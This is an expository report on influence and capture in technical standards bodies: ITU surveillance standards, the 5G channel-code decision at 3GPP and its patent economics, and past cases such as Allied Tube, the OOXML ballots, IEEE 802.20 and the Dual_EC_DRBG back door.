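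IEEE also developed a face recognition standard. Its *Standard for Technical Requirements for Face Recognition Systems*, published in 2023 as standard 2945, covers system architecture and functional, performance and security requirements. The ITU draft covered similar topics, and IEEE was already drafting its standard in December 2020, while the ITU item was still open. That overlap does not show that anyone moved the project from one body to the other. Common authors or matching text would be evidence of a link, but IEEE's description of the project does not name who led it.

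### Later uses of TAP

At the April 2021 meeting where it dropped F.FRAVSReqs, Study Group 16 moved another text from AAP to TAP, this one on distributed ledgers (shared databases of the kind behind cryptocurrencies). Members can also ask for the change later in the process. ITU's *TSB AAP-85* (2020), a notice about texts under AAP, includes a status code for those that have moved to TAP.

ITU (2025) lists 20 work items that the group had under TAP between 2022 and 2024. Seven were approved, two were not, and eleven carried over to the next study period, including several on generative AI. The list does not show which items had started under AAP.

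In July 2023 ITU approved one of the two items on drones, F.749.16 on express deliveries, but not the other, F.749.17 on drones that use machine vision. It also failed to approve a text on remote driving that November. Machine vision is closer to surveillance than parcel delivery is, so similar worries may have counted against F.749.17, but ITU's list doesn't include reasons. The approvals show that TAP does not always block a text. By then the group was also using TAP for a video surveillance platform for power grids, which it would probably have sent to AAP a few years earlier.

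### Who writes ITU texts

In some ITU-T groups, hardly anyone outside East Asia takes part in the drafting. Members submitted 142 contributions to the March 2021 meeting of Study Group 13, which works on future networks. Teleanu found that 56 percent came from Chinese organisations and 35 percent from South Korean ones, leaving about 13 contributions from the rest of the world. She also examined 156 work items related to 5G. Chinese editors led 42 percent of them and shared the editing of another 31 percent, while Korean editors led 8 percent and Japanese editors 5 percent.

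Part of this imbalance comes from Western companies' preference for other bodies. In the face recognition dispute, Western governments appear in the record mainly as objectors to a text that others had written. Governments can stop a bad text by objecting, but this gives them less influence over the details of the texts that pass.

Teleanu concluded that ITU's consensus rules work fairly well to keep one participant from dominating. She based this partly on 27 interviews, mostly with people who had taken part in standards work, but she could not interview any Chinese participants. The approved surveillance texts also suggest a limit to her conclusion, because consensus protects against a proposal only if someone is willing to oppose it.

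### The New IP proposal

The dispute over New IP, a proposed new internet protocol, ran at about the same time. In September 2019 Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked ITU-T to consider designing a new protocol system for future networks. They were asking for a study and had not yet drafted a standard. Unlike the papers on face recognition, their proposal had a Chinese ministry among its authors.

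According to Wouters, the EU, its member states and the United Kingdom replied that they saw no evidence that the existing bodies had failed. They wanted the work to stay at the IETF, where anyone can take part, and warned that the proposal could split the internet into locally controlled networks. Other critics feared that the proposal would make monitoring easier. Huawei denied any plan to change how the internet is governed, and said that the proposed shut-off function would help networks under attack to block hostile traffic.

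Two study groups considered new Questions based on New IP but could not agree to adopt them. The proposal therefore stopped before any drafting began, and the choice between AAP and TAP never arose. The face recognition item had passed this first step in 2017, so its opponents later had to stop a project already under way.

Accounts differ on whether New IP, which many people cite as a case of forum shopping, went to the IETF before the ITU. According to Rühlig, the IETF rejected the idea before it went to the ITU. Teleanu dates the presentations at IETF meetings to November 2019 and March 2020, after the first ITU proposal. She also reports that some IETF participants might have taken up parts of the design, but its supporters wanted to discuss only the whole.

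Meanwhile, ETSI hosted a project on "non-IP networking", which started from a similar complaint about existing protocols and would also be incompatible with today's internet. It received far less attention. Teleanu argues that anyone who wants to keep the internet interoperable should examine all such proposals, no matter who makes them or where.

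## How did companies gain influence over 5G, and what part did patents play?

Companies gained influence over 5G mainly by supplying the technology and the engineers. 3GPP has a support team but no laboratory, so member companies bring designs to its meetings, test each other's claims and bargain over what goes into the specification. If a company holds patents on a design that gets in, it can charge everyone who builds a 5G phone or base station.

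### How a design gets into the specification

3GPP divides its work among three technical specification groups. One covers the radio network, another the core network and terminals, and the third services and overall architecture. Each has working groups, such as RAN1, which designs the signals that pass between a phone and a mast. Under the *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2024), a new work item needs at least four supporting members, whose names go on record. Each membership counts separately, so a company with four could in principle meet the requirement alone.

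Members then submit many contributions. 3GPP (2016) lists more than 2,300 numbered documents for RAN1's five-day meeting in Lisbon in October 2016. Many set out one company's design or test results. Others, usually titled "way forward", propose what the group should agree, and companies collect signatures for them. Nobody can read 2,300 documents in a week, which favours companies with enough delegates to share the reading. The group can't discuss them all either. At RAN1's previous meeting, the session on error-correcting codes dealt with 41 documents and did not get to another 56.

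Under the rules, groups should seek consensus on everything, preferably through informal methods such as a show of hands. If that fails, the chair can call a vote, and a proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast. ITIF found that groups rarely hold formal votes on technical questions. The high threshold makes it easier to block a proposal than to force one through, since 30 votes out of 100 can stop it.

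When the choice is between two options, the chair puts each as a separate yes-or-no question and decides which comes first. If the first passes, the second is not put to a vote. The order matters only if both options could reach 71 percent, which requires at least 42 percent of voters to be willing to vote for either.

The 2024 rules also limit a company and its subsidiaries to a combined 16 votes in a ballot, with at most eight cast through any one regional partner organisation. At a physical meeting, a member can carry proxies for up to five others. A note in the rules recommends proxies for "coordinating company positions" where a large company has several memberships. Coordination within a company is therefore legitimate at 3GPP, unlike the bloc voting between separate companies that critics of China allege.

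Other rules restrict who leads the groups. Chairs serve two-year terms, and after two in a row they must step down if someone else stands. A chair and vice-chairs should not come from the same region or corporate group unless there is no other candidate. A member who thinks a chair is biased can insist that the minutes record the objection and take it to 3GPP's coordination group.

3GPP members earn their votes by attending meetings. Stephen Hayes, who chairs the group that maintains these rules, says a company should show commitment by taking part in the work before it helps make decisions. The pandemic disrupted this system because only physical meetings counted. According to Hayes's *Procedures for the New Age*, 3GPP changed the rules in March 2022 so that members could also earn votes online, though a little less easily. It then paused formal votes for each group's next two meetings so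 that companies shut out during the pandemic could catch up.

### What the contribution counts show

The market research firm ABI Research counted contributions to 3GPP's work on 5G in 2023. *ABI Research*, a post on the IEEE Communications Society's blog, gives the totals for the most active companies. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Company | Contributions | Approved | Share approved |
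|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 43,753 | 15,266 | 35% |
| Ericsson | 36,375 | 11,601 | 32% |
| Nokia | 23,112 | 7,553 | 33% |
| Qualcomm | 18,471 | 5,523 | 30% |
| Samsung | 16,464 | 3,548 | 22% |
| ZTE | 15,291 | 3,415 | 22% |
| Intel | 10,770 | 2,151 | 20% |
| LG | 10,139 | 1,396 | 14% |
| CATT | 9,792 | 1,934 | 20% |
| vivo | 8,367 | 1,205 | 14% |
| MediaTek | 7,766 | 1,848 | 24% |

Huawei had more approvals than Ericsson mostly because it made more submissions. At Ericsson's approval rate, Huawei would still have had about 13,950 approvals, some 2,350 more than Ericsson. Its higher approval rate added about 1,300 more.

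The rates give little support to the idea that Chinese companies help each other's proposals succeed. ZTE does about as well as Samsung, vivo about as well as LG, and CATT, a Chinese research institute, about as well as Intel. The four companies with the highest rates, which come from China, Sweden, Finland and the United States, are all large and had worked on several earlier generations of mobile technology.

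An approval rate does not measure how important a company's papers are, though. A company that consults its rivals first and submits only what they will accept will have a high rate even if its technology is no better. Joint papers also complicate the totals. Twelve members, including Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and Qualcomm, signed one Lisbon paper on short uplink transmissions, and an analyst could credit it to all of them or only to the first one listed. Following one decision helps show how influence works.

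### The choice of codes in 2016

Radio links corrupt some of the bits they carry. A channel code adds redundant bits so the receiver can find and repair the errors. 4G used turbo codes for data, and in 2016 RAN1 had to decide whether 5G should keep them or switch to either low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes or polar codes.

Robert Gallager proposed LDPC codes in the early 1960s, but the hardware of the time could not decode them effectively, and they received little attention until the 1990s, according to *Demystifying 5G Polar and LDPC Codes* (2025). They suit large blocks of data at high speed because a decoder can do much of the work in parallel. Erdal Arıkan, a Turkish professor, invented the much newer polar codes, and Huawei (2018) gave him a special award for his work.

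LDPC codes were older than polar codes, and ABI Research noted that their basic patents had expired, while those on polar codes were still in force. The remaining LDPC patents were spread among companies along the supply chain, with no dominant owner. A company with early polar patents therefore had more to gain if polar codes were chosen, and Huawei led the group backing them.

Companies did not at first divide by nationality. At the Gothenburg meeting in August 2016, the Chinese companies ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo supported LDPC for data, as did Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and Intel. China Mobile and China Unicom signed Huawei's paper in favour of polar codes, but so did Deutsche Telekom, Vodafone and Telecom Italia. CATT sided with Ericsson and LG, who wanted turbo codes for at least some uses. The group agreed to choose the data code at its Lisbon meeting, "including agreeing on the observations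 that led to the decision", according to the chair's notes quoted in *Observations on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (AccelerComm, Ericsson and others, 2016).

By the Lisbon meeting, the four main options were LDPC alone, polar alone, LDPC with turbo, and LDPC with polar. AccelerComm, Ericsson and others' *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016) argued for LDPC with turbo and warned of "significant risk" in polar codes, which nobody had yet used in a commercial product. ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo now supported LDPC with polar. So did Deutsche Telekom, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek, the American patent owner InterDigital and the Indian operator Reliance Jio.

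The papers a company signed did not reliably show what it would later insist on. Reliance Jio signed in support of LDPC alone and also in support of the combination. More than two dozen members signed a paper for polar codes alone, but when the chair asked how many codes the data channel should have, only Huawei still insisted on polar as the single code. TechNode (2018) describes this step as a vote that LDPC won, but it may have been closer to a record of positions, since the group kept negotiating afterwards.

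The group also compared test results. A Chinese blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, reproduces the summary that Huawei submitted in Lisbon. In results from Huawei, ZTE and the Chinese chip designer Spreadtrum, polar codes with a powerful decoder made fewer errors than LDPC at every block length tested. For a simpler decoder, Huawei claimed an advantage only on small blocks, citing tests by Nokia. Nokia's result deserves more weight than Huawei's own because Nokia supported LDPC.

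The session ran until about three in the morning, according to Lenovo vice president Huang Ying, whose account appears in China Policy's *global 5G standards*. The group chose LDPC for larger data blocks. It left the next meeting to choose a code for smaller blocks and to set the dividing line between the two, somewhere from 128 to 1,024 bits. The chair of the coding session came from Nokia. There is no sign that this affected the outcome, but a Huawei chair would probably have attracted more suspicion.

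RAN1 met in Reno, Nevada, in November and agreed to use LDPC for all data and polar codes for the control channel, in both directions. The control channel carries short instructions, such as when a phone may transmit. The main alternative to polar codes for that channel was the convolutional code from 4G, which Ericsson, Nokia and LG had supported in Gothenburg. A reader who was at the meeting commented on the blog 3G4G (2016) that three companies had presented working polar decoders, two of them with results from chips. If so, supporters of polar codes had at least partly answered the objection about risk.

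The agreement covered only mobile broadband and left the codes for 5G's other uses undecided. *The Politics of 5G Standardization* (2016), by Signals Research Group analysts who attended, called it "an agreement of sorts".

### Lenovo's change of side

In Lisbon, Lenovo and its subsidiary Motorola Mobility had supported only LDPC. Huang said that Lenovo and Huawei discussed their differences after that meeting. In Reno, Lenovo supported polar codes, and Huawei publicly thanked it.

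The story reached the Chinese public only in May 2018, when a post on the question-and-answer site Zhihu drew attention to Lenovo's earlier position. The United States had just imposed a seven-year ban on ZTE buying American components, and many Chinese readers saw support for Qualcomm's preferred code as treachery. Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, and its chairman replied in an open letter. According to Caixin Global's *Patriotic Storm Trips Up Lenovo* (2018), Liu said Lenovo had followed two principles, protecting its own interests and safeguarding national and industrial development.

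Liu also wrote, in a passage that TechNode translated, that Lenovo had "resolutely" chosen polar codes for the sake of the country's industrial cooperation, although it had built up "very little technical support" for them. He said that he and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, agreed that Chinese companies should be united.

This is unusually direct evidence that national loyalty influenced a company's position at 3GPP. It doesn't show that a government ordered that position, since Liu describes talks between two companies. He was also writing during a public campaign against Lenovo and had good reason to make the decision sound patriotic. Huang, speaking for the same company, said that 3GPP debates were mainly technical and concerned company interests rather than national ones.

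According to ITIF, those who allege bloc voting believe that Chinese companies expect punishment if they vote differently from the others. In Lenovo's case, the known punishment came from the public eighteen months after the decision, even though Lenovo had supported Huawei in the end. It may still have changed later behaviour, because a Chinese company that prefers a foreign design now knows that its position could become a scandal at home.

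### Was the result capture or compromise?

The stronger evidence of coordination may be that ZTE, Xiaomi, Oppo and vivo all changed position in the same direction between August and October. But MediaTek and InterDigital, which had no obligation to Beijing, made the same change. Supporting the new option also did not require companies to give up much, because they could keep LDPC, which they had wanted from the start, for the large blocks where it worked best.

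Polar codes also had a respectable technical case on the control channel, where messages are short. *A Golden Decade of Polar Codes* (2023), a survey, compared 5G's polar codes with 4G's turbo codes and an LDPC design that Qualcomm had proposed. When only a fifth of the transmitted bits carried information, polar codes beat turbo codes by 0.5 to 1 decibel, so they needed roughly 11 to 21 percent less signal power for the same reliability. Their advantage over LDPC was often small. These results make the choice look reasonable, but they come from finished designs and do not prove that every delegate in Reno had equally good evidence.

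Huawei also wanted polar codes for data, the more valuable part of the standard, but didn't get them. Its opponents had the time and expertise to test its claims, and they kept that part. Polar's supporters included European operators that would have to buy the equipment. On the available record, the decision was a compromise, with some national solidarity on the Chinese side. To establish capture, one would need to show that convolutional or LDPC codes would have served the control channel as well at lower cost, and that the group would have chosen them if Chinese companies had decided separately.

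### How a patent becomes income

An essential patent gives its owner more power than an ordinary one, because nobody can implement the standard without it. Before a standards group chooses between two designs, the owner of one has to compete with the other. Once millions of phones contain the chosen design, switching is impractical and its owner could demand far more than the invention was worth.

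Standards bodies use two rules to guard against this. First, members must disclose patents that may be essential to a standard, so that the group can consider them while it can still choose a different technology. 3GPP leaves this to its regional partners, such as ETSI in Europe, and its coordination group keeps a register of the declarations they receive. Second, patent owners are asked to promise to license their essential patents on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. If an owner refuses, the body can look for a way to write the standard without the patented technology.

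Neither rule sets a price. Companies negotiate licences in private, and when they fail to agree, courts decide what FRAND means. In 2023, a court in Chongqing set worldwide royalty rates in a dispute between Nokia and the Chinese phone maker OPPO, and the rates varied with a country's level of development. According to MLex (2026), the same court is now handling a dispute over 5G patents between ZTE and Samsung.

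Courts can set royalties by starting from comparable licences that companies have already signed. They can also work from the top down, by estimating what all the essential patents are worth together and giving each owner a share. The number of patents matters in the second method, and that number usually comes from the companies' own declarations.

Counts of declared patents overstate how many are essential. ETSI records declarations but does not check whether each patent is essential. Companies often declare patents while a specification is still a draft, and the standards group may later drop the feature that a patent covers. A patent office may also narrow an application until it no longer matches the standard. Companies have a reason to declare too many patents, since they risk losing the right to enforce any they leave out and face almost no penalty for extra declarations.

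Suppose a court values all the patents in a phone at $10, and two companies own them all. One has declared 100 patents, all essential, and the other has declared 300, of which 100 are essential. If the court divides the money in proportion to the number of patents declared, the first company gets $2.50 and the second gets $7.50, although they own the same number of essential patents.

Disclosure rules also affect the count. *Disclosure rules and declared essential patents* (Bekkers, Catalini and colleagues, 2023) compared standards bodies and found that their rules influence which patents companies disclose. Some bodies accept a blanket statement that a company will license whatever essential patents it has, while others want a list. The same company could therefore appear to own many essential patents at one body and almost none at another.

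Researchers have tried to correct the counts without examining every patent by hand. *Truly Standard-Essential Patents?* compares the wording of patents and standards, and treats close similarity as a sign of essentiality. By this measure, the share of declared patents that are probably essential differs considerably between companies, so applying the same discount to every company would not correct the counts.

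### Patents filed just before meetings

In *Just-in-time patents and the development of standards*, Kang and Bekkers (2015) matched patent filings to the dates of mobile standards meetings and the people who attended. They found that many companies applied for patents shortly before a meeting and then sent the inventors to negotiate the patented technology into the standard.

The timing alone has an innocent explanation. In Europe, an inventor who publishes an invention before applying for a patent generally loses the right to one, and 3GPP's contributions are public, so an honest company with a good idea would also file just before submitting its paper. But Kang and Bekkers also found that these patents had lower technical merit than others. This is more troubling, because the innocent explanation gives no obvious reason for them to be worse.

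However, a patent's merit is hard to measure. Economists commonly judge it by how often later patents cite the patent, but a modest invention that solves a practical problem in a standard may attract few citations. An earlier version of the study, *Just-in-Time Inventions and the Development of Standards* (Kang and Bekkers, 2013), covered the main 3G and 4G standards and found the practice concentrated among certain companies, especially those that had led the previous generation. These were mainly European and American companies, and they had learned to combine patents with meeting attendance before Chinese companies became prominent at 3GPP.

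Bekkers et al. (2011) reached a related conclusion about 3G. Companies were more likely to claim a patent as essential if it was technically valuable or if they had been heavily involved in writing the standard, and involvement mattered more. Since patent owners make these claims themselves, the effect of involvement may partly reflect eagerness to declare patents essential rather than success in getting technology adopted.

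Together these studies show that attending meetings helps a company acquire patents it can license, including some of doubtful value. They do not identify features that a group would have left out of a standard if nobody had held patents on them. Identifying them would require comparing the standard, clause by clause, with the alternatives the group rejected.

### Who owns 5G patents now

Huawei, Qualcomm, Samsung and Ericsson lead a ranking of patent owners that LexisNexis (2026) published in January 2026. The ranking combines the number of declared patent families (groups of patents on the same invention), an estimate of their value, and contributions to 3GPP. Of the top 50 owners, 14 are headquartered in China, 9 each in Japan and the United States, 7 in Europe, 5 each in Taiwan and South Korea, and 1 in Canada.

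MLex, which belongs to a division of LexisNexis, reports that Huawei ranks first by number of patent families and by contributions, with Ericsson and Nokia second and third for contributions. Qualcomm ranks first when the ranking weights patents by citations and by the countries they cover. ip fray's *Latest Patently rankings* reports that a competing ranking by the data company Patently also puts Huawei first, and that LG has overtaken Samsung to enter its top three for mobile patents.

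LexisNexis tried to improve its data by comparing ETSI's public records with the internal records of 35 companies. This helps establish what each company has declared and which subsidiary owns it, but not whether the patents are essential. LexisNexis estimates that 5G licensing is worth about $15 billion a year, so a one-point share is worth $150 million a year. It also sells patent data to the companies competing for these shares, so it has a commercial interest in stressing the importance of accurate data.

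According to MLex, China's subsidies for standards work have also led to earlier and more frequent patent declarations, which may have inflated some Chinese totals. American companies have mostly paid for their own standards work. That may be changing, since the US Patent and Trademark Office recently announced a pilot programme to encourage small companies and universities to take part.

### What limited any one company

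No company could write the 5G standard alone, because its rivals had to build products to the same standard. The base stations, chips and phones in a network come from different suppliers and must work together. Ericsson, Nokia, Samsung and Qualcomm therefore had strong reasons to test whatever Huawei proposed, and the laboratories to do it. A weak error-correcting code would have hurt their own products, and they would have found the weakness in simulations or, at the latest, in trial networks.

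Companies also needed each other's support on hundreds of other questions. Huawei and Qualcomm argued over codes in Lisbon, but in the same week they signed joint papers on the design of the downlink control channel and on how a phone first connects to the network. A company that forced through a bad proposal or broke a promise would have to face the same delegates at the next meeting.

The 2016 compromise has lasted. 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026), a draft for a February 2026 meeting, takes LDPC and polar codes as the baseline for 6G. This suggests that the codes work well enough for rival vendors to keep them, though chip makers also have an interest in reusing designs they have already paid for. Keeping the codes may also let patent owners who won a place in 5G collect royalties for another generation.

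These limits protect the quality of the network better than they protect the people who pay for it. A phone with an unnecessary patented feature works just as well as one without it, so trials won't reveal the problem. Large vendors may not mind much, because they can trade licences with each other and each has its own patents to include. The cost falls mainly on device makers with few patents and on their customers, who are seldom represented in RAN1.

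## When have standards bodies been captured before, and what stopped it?

Huawei's rivals already had their own engineers and votes in the 5G standards process. In older disputes, one side brought in new voters or concealed information the others needed. Some of those involved broke no written rule, which made them harder to stop.

### Steel makers and a plastic tube

The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private American body, publishes the National Electrical Code, which sets requirements for wiring in buildings. In 1978 Carlon, a subsidiary of Indian Head, asked NFPA to allow a flexible plastic tube for carrying wires through walls and floors. The tube competed with steel conduit, which the Code already allowed. An NFPA panel rejected the proposal at first, then approved it in December 1979. The final decision was left to members at the annual meeting in May 1980.

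Anyone who had been a member for 30 days could vote, and a simple majority of those present was enough. Allied Tube & Conduit, the country's largest producer of steel conduit, signed up 155 people and paid their dues and expenses, according to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission's *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*. The recruits included employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. Other steel companies brought the total to 230, and Carlon lost by 394 votes to 390. Allied's own lawyer gave these numbers at oral argument, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript, *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988).

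Packing the meeting worked because so few members attended. Only 784 of NFPA's 31,500 members voted, so the steel makers controlled 29 percent of the vote with less than 1 percent of the membership. If all 230 of their voters opposed the tube, the other voters favoured it by 390 to 164.

Carlon appealed to NFPA's Standards Council and its board of directors, and lost both times. It then asked for an interim amendment. The directors refused, partly because they still had doubts about safety. In October 1981 Carlon sued under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. The jury found that Allied had kept to NFPA's rules and that Carlon had had an effective appeal. But it also found that Allied had "subverted" the consensus process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it set damages at $3.8 million, which the law triples.

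The trial judge threw out the verdict. In *Noerr* (1961), the Supreme Court had ruled that the Sherman Act does not cover political activity, including a deceptive publicity campaign by railways against truckers. The judge reasoned that NFPA resembled a legislature because so many governments adopt its Code. Allied's lawyer later told the Supreme Court that 26 states had adopted it word for word and 19 with amendments.

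An appeals court disagreed, and in June 1988 the U.S. Supreme Court upheld its ruling by seven votes to two in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* The majority held that "literal compliance" with an association's rules does not by itself make such conduct valid. An association cannot excuse its members' anticompetitive behaviour by adopting rules too weak to prevent it.

The judgment covers only the harm a standard does by its own force in the market, for example when inspectors and insurers follow it voluntarily. Carlon did not claim damages for sales it lost where a government had written the Code into law. If a standard has most of its effect through legislation, a victim of vote packing may recover only a small part of its loss.

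The steel makers may also have been right about the tube. There was scientific evidence that it was dangerous in a fire, and when NFPA approved the tube in 1984, it limited its use to buildings of up to three storeys. At the oral argument, Justice Scalia asked Carlon's lawyer, Fredric Yerman, why an exclusion that might be justified on safety grounds should become illegal because of how the companies achieved it. Yerman replied that the right standard was the consensus NFPA would have reached without the packing. He accepted that the steel makers could have campaigned together against the tube with accurate data, even for purely commercial reasons. On this view, which fits the definition of capture used here, Allied captured the vote whether or not the tube was safe.

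The Court had decided a related case in 1982, *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel*. Competitors of Hydrolevel who held positions in the society had issued a false interpretation of one of its codes, which at least 45 states had adopted. The interpretation made Hydrolevel's product very hard to sell, even though the text of the code had not changed. The Court held the society liable because these members had acted with its apparent authority.

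### Microsoft's file format at ISO and IEC

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the file format of Microsoft's Word, Excel and PowerPoint. An ISO standard would help Microsoft win government contracts, and a rival format, the Open Document Format, already had one. In December 2006 Ecma International, an industry standards body, published OOXML as its own standard and submitted it to JTC 1, the joint ISO/IEC committee for information technology, under a fast-track procedure. A fast-track text skips working-group drafting and committee revision and goes almost directly to a ballot of national bodies.

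Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals* (2008) reproduces the paper in which the heads of ISO and IEC described the process. National bodies first had 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards, and 20 replied. The JTC 1 secretariat and ISO and IEC staff could have called a meeting about these replies, but they decided that only the national bodies could settle the issues, and opened a five-month ballot that closed on 2 September 2007.

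In the months before the deadline, eleven countries upgraded from O-member to P-member of JTC 1, which gave their votes more weight. Computerworld's *Critics* lists the eleven, including Côte d'Ivoire, Cyprus, Jamaica, Malta, Pakistan and Venezuela, and reports that the committee's secretary confirmed their right to vote. *P Country Upgrades Continue*, a critic's blog post, reports that membership of SC 34, the document formats subcommittee, rose from 23 to 48 that year.

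*Name'n and Shame'n Where the Credit is Due* reports that seven of the eleven countries voted for OOXML and then did not vote in a later ballot. That fits vote packing, but it doesn't show who persuaded these countries to join the committee. Opponents blamed lobbying by Microsoft, but some governments may have cared about office documents and not about the rest of the committee's work.

The first ballot failed anyway. It needed approval from two-thirds of P-members and 75 percent of all national bodies, but got 53 percent and 74 percent. JTC 1 had 41 P-members at the time, according to an ISO notice quoted in *ooXML* (Leenaars, 2007). At most 22 of them could have approved, so those seven newcomers cast at least three in ten of the P-members' yes votes.

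### The annulled vote in Sweden

Sweden's vote on OOXML shows how easily a company could gain votes inside a national body. The Swedish Standards Institute had discussed OOXML for six months, and most members of its working group seemed likely to reject it. Then 23 organisations joined shortly before the group met on 27 August 2007. The group approved OOXML by 25 votes to 6, with 3 abstentions, according to The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007). If all the newcomers voted, they cast about two-thirds of the votes.

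Linux Pro Magazine's *Allegations of Microsoft Influencing Vote on OpenXML in Sweden* (2007) reported that FFII, a group that campaigns for a free information infrastructure, said around 20 of the 23 were Microsoft partners and 19 had applied after 23 August. The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007) reported that a small company paid 2,000 kronor to join SIS and 15,000 for a seat in the working group. At that rate, 23 seats would have cost a little over $50,000. An SIS spokeswoman told the newspaper that its rules did not prevent companies from joining at the last minute.

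The newcomers sat in the same room as the established members, so the affair became public within two days. Patrik Fältström, a well-known Swedish internet engineer, accused Microsoft of bringing in its partners. Microsoft acknowledged that an employee had emailed two of them offering compensation, but said this was against its policy and denied buying votes. Microsoft added in *Open XML* that IBM had called many of the same partners and urged them to join and vote no. Both sides therefore recruited late members, though the result suggests that Microsoft recruited many more.

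SIS annulled the vote on 30 August. According to daniel.haxx.se's *SIS declares voting invalid* (2007), its stated reason was that one organisation had voted more than once, not that others had arrived late. Sweden abstained because there was no time for a second vote before the international deadline. If nobody had voted twice, SIS would have had no obvious rule for overturning the result.

### The second OOXML ballot and the four appeals

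After the failed ballot, delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008 to deal with the national bodies' comments, to which Ecma had prepared 1,027 responses. South Africa counted 67 responses that the meeting discussed. By Brazil's count, the delegates settled 838 responses, or 82 percent of the total, by a default vote. The delegates had chosen this method by 29 votes to none, with 2 abstentions, but Brazil said they had picked it only as the least bad option.

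National bodies then had until 29 March to change their votes, without a revised text to read. This time 75 percent of P-members and 86 percent of all national bodies approved.

It is hard to tell whether the late upgrades decided the result. Suppose 32 P-members voted yes or no, which would mean 24 approved. Without the seven countries that had backed OOXML in 2007 and later stopped voting, 17 of 25 would have approved, or 68 percent, still enough to pass. But if all eleven newcomers voted yes, only 13 of the other 21 approved, or 62 percent, and the standard would have failed without the newcomers.

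Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa complained that large multinationals could influence many national bodies and that the resulting block votes overrode other countries' legitimate concerns. All four objected that they had not received the final text, which the rules required within a month of the meeting. Venezuela appealed even though it had voted for OOXML in 2007 and was one of the eleven late upgrades. Its national body wrote that the process had required everyone to analyse "far too much information in far too little time".

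Alan Bryden and Aharon Amit, who headed ISO and IEC, advised their management boards to reject all four appeals. They agreed that the final text was missing but called this "irrelevant", since national bodies were voting on the original draft and the changes agreed in Geneva. They argued that it was for national bodies to judge whether there had been enough time, and that they had done so by voting. They also noted that Brazil technically had no right to appeal, because it was only an O-member of JTC 1. None of the appeals won the two-thirds support it needed on the boards to proceed, and in August 2008 ISO and IEC cleared the standard for publication.

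Bryden and Amit mainly asked whether JTC 1 had followed its procedures. Checking this cannot reveal whether a national body was packed, because the vote that reaches ISO still looks valid. In Allied Tube, the Supreme Court had refused to consider only whether procedures were followed. But Carlon could take its case to an outside court, while the four countries had to appeal to the organisations whose decision they were disputing.

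OOXML is still a weaker case of capture than Allied Tube. Microsoft's competitors were lobbying too, and the Ecma committee had included Apple, Novell, the British Library and the US Library of Congress. A slower process might have led to a better text rather than a rejection. The damage to the committee is easier to document. *OOXML Payback Time as Global Standards Work in SC 34* quotes notices from 2007 that welcomed SC 34's new members and reminded them to vote in every ballot, after a "disappointing response" to the previous ballot.

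### Consultants in an IEEE working group

IEEE's 802.20 working group was developing a mobile broadband standard that Qualcomm and Kyocera favoured. It would have competed with WiMAX, which Intel, Samsung and Motorola backed. Participants voted as individuals, so a company could gain votes through consultants whose ties to it were not obvious.

Members from Intel and Motorola appealed, alleging that several consultants were voting as a bloc for Qualcomm. The group's chair, Jerry Upton, acknowledged that he was a Qualcomm consultant, according to Next TV's *802.20 Standards Work Group Halted at IEEE*.

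IEEE's standards arm had been reviewing the 802.20 group for several months when it warned participants on 5 May 2006. *Update on IEEE 802.20* (Mills, 2006) quotes its concern that disclosures of "true affiliations" were "materially incomplete" and that the group "has become dominated". The Standards Board, chaired by Steve Mills, suspended the group on 15 June. According to IEEE-SA (2006), the board acted because the group had become unusually contentious, with three appeals pending, and because a preliminary investigation had found a lack of transparency, possible dominance and other irregularities.

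The board then invited anyone with relevant facts to submit them by the end of August. In September it announced that it would replace all the group's officers and set up new committees to run the ballot and handle comments, as Converge Digest reported. It also tightened the rules on disclosing affiliations.

Qualcomm, in turn, accused Intel and Motorola of stalling the work to protect WiMAX, according to Urgent Communications' *IEEE halts work on 802.20 standard*. Motorola said it only wanted the group to follow IEEE's procedures. Both sides' accusations could be true, since a suspension of several months helped WiMAX's backers however sound their appeals were. The board dealt with the alleged bias by replacing the officers, but it let the project continue, even though WiMAX's backers could have gained from ending it.

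The published documents justify an intervention but do not prove capture. They refer to "possible" dominance and do not identify any part of the draft that the consultants' votes changed. The board could act on this evidence without proving that anyone had cast an invalid vote, because IEEE requires openness, balance and the absence of domination.

### A random number generator with a back door

Encryption depends on random numbers that an attacker cannot predict. Dual_EC_DRBG, a generator that the US National Security Agency (NSA) designed, produces its numbers from two fixed points on a mathematical curve. Anyone who knows a secret relationship between the points can work out the generator's internal state from a small amount of its output, and then predict what it will produce next. Whoever chooses the points can choose them so that only they know this relationship.

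Ashur and Luykx's *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* describes the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG as backdoored and notes that ISO standardised it in November 2005, before NIST did. In 2007, Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson showed publicly that such a back door was possible. They could not show that anyone held the key, and the generator remained in the standards. Suspicion turned to the NSA in 2013, when newspapers published documents leaked by Edward Snowden about the agency's efforts to weaken encryption. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it.

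This is the most serious of these cases. The NSA only needed the committees to accept two numbers without asking how it had chosen them, so it didn't have to recruit extra voters. The people best able to see the problem could publish a warning but had no vote.

### The refusal of Simon and Speck

In autumn 2014 the American national body proposed two more NSA designs, the cipher families Simon and Speck, to SC 27, the security subcommittee of JTC 1. The ciphers are for devices with little computing power. The NSA had published them in 2013 without a security analysis or an explanation of the design. ESMT's *The NSA still gets their way when it comes to cryptographic standards* says cryptographers consider both the analysis and the explanation essential, and attributes the distrust of Simon and Speck to their omission and the memory of Dual_EC.

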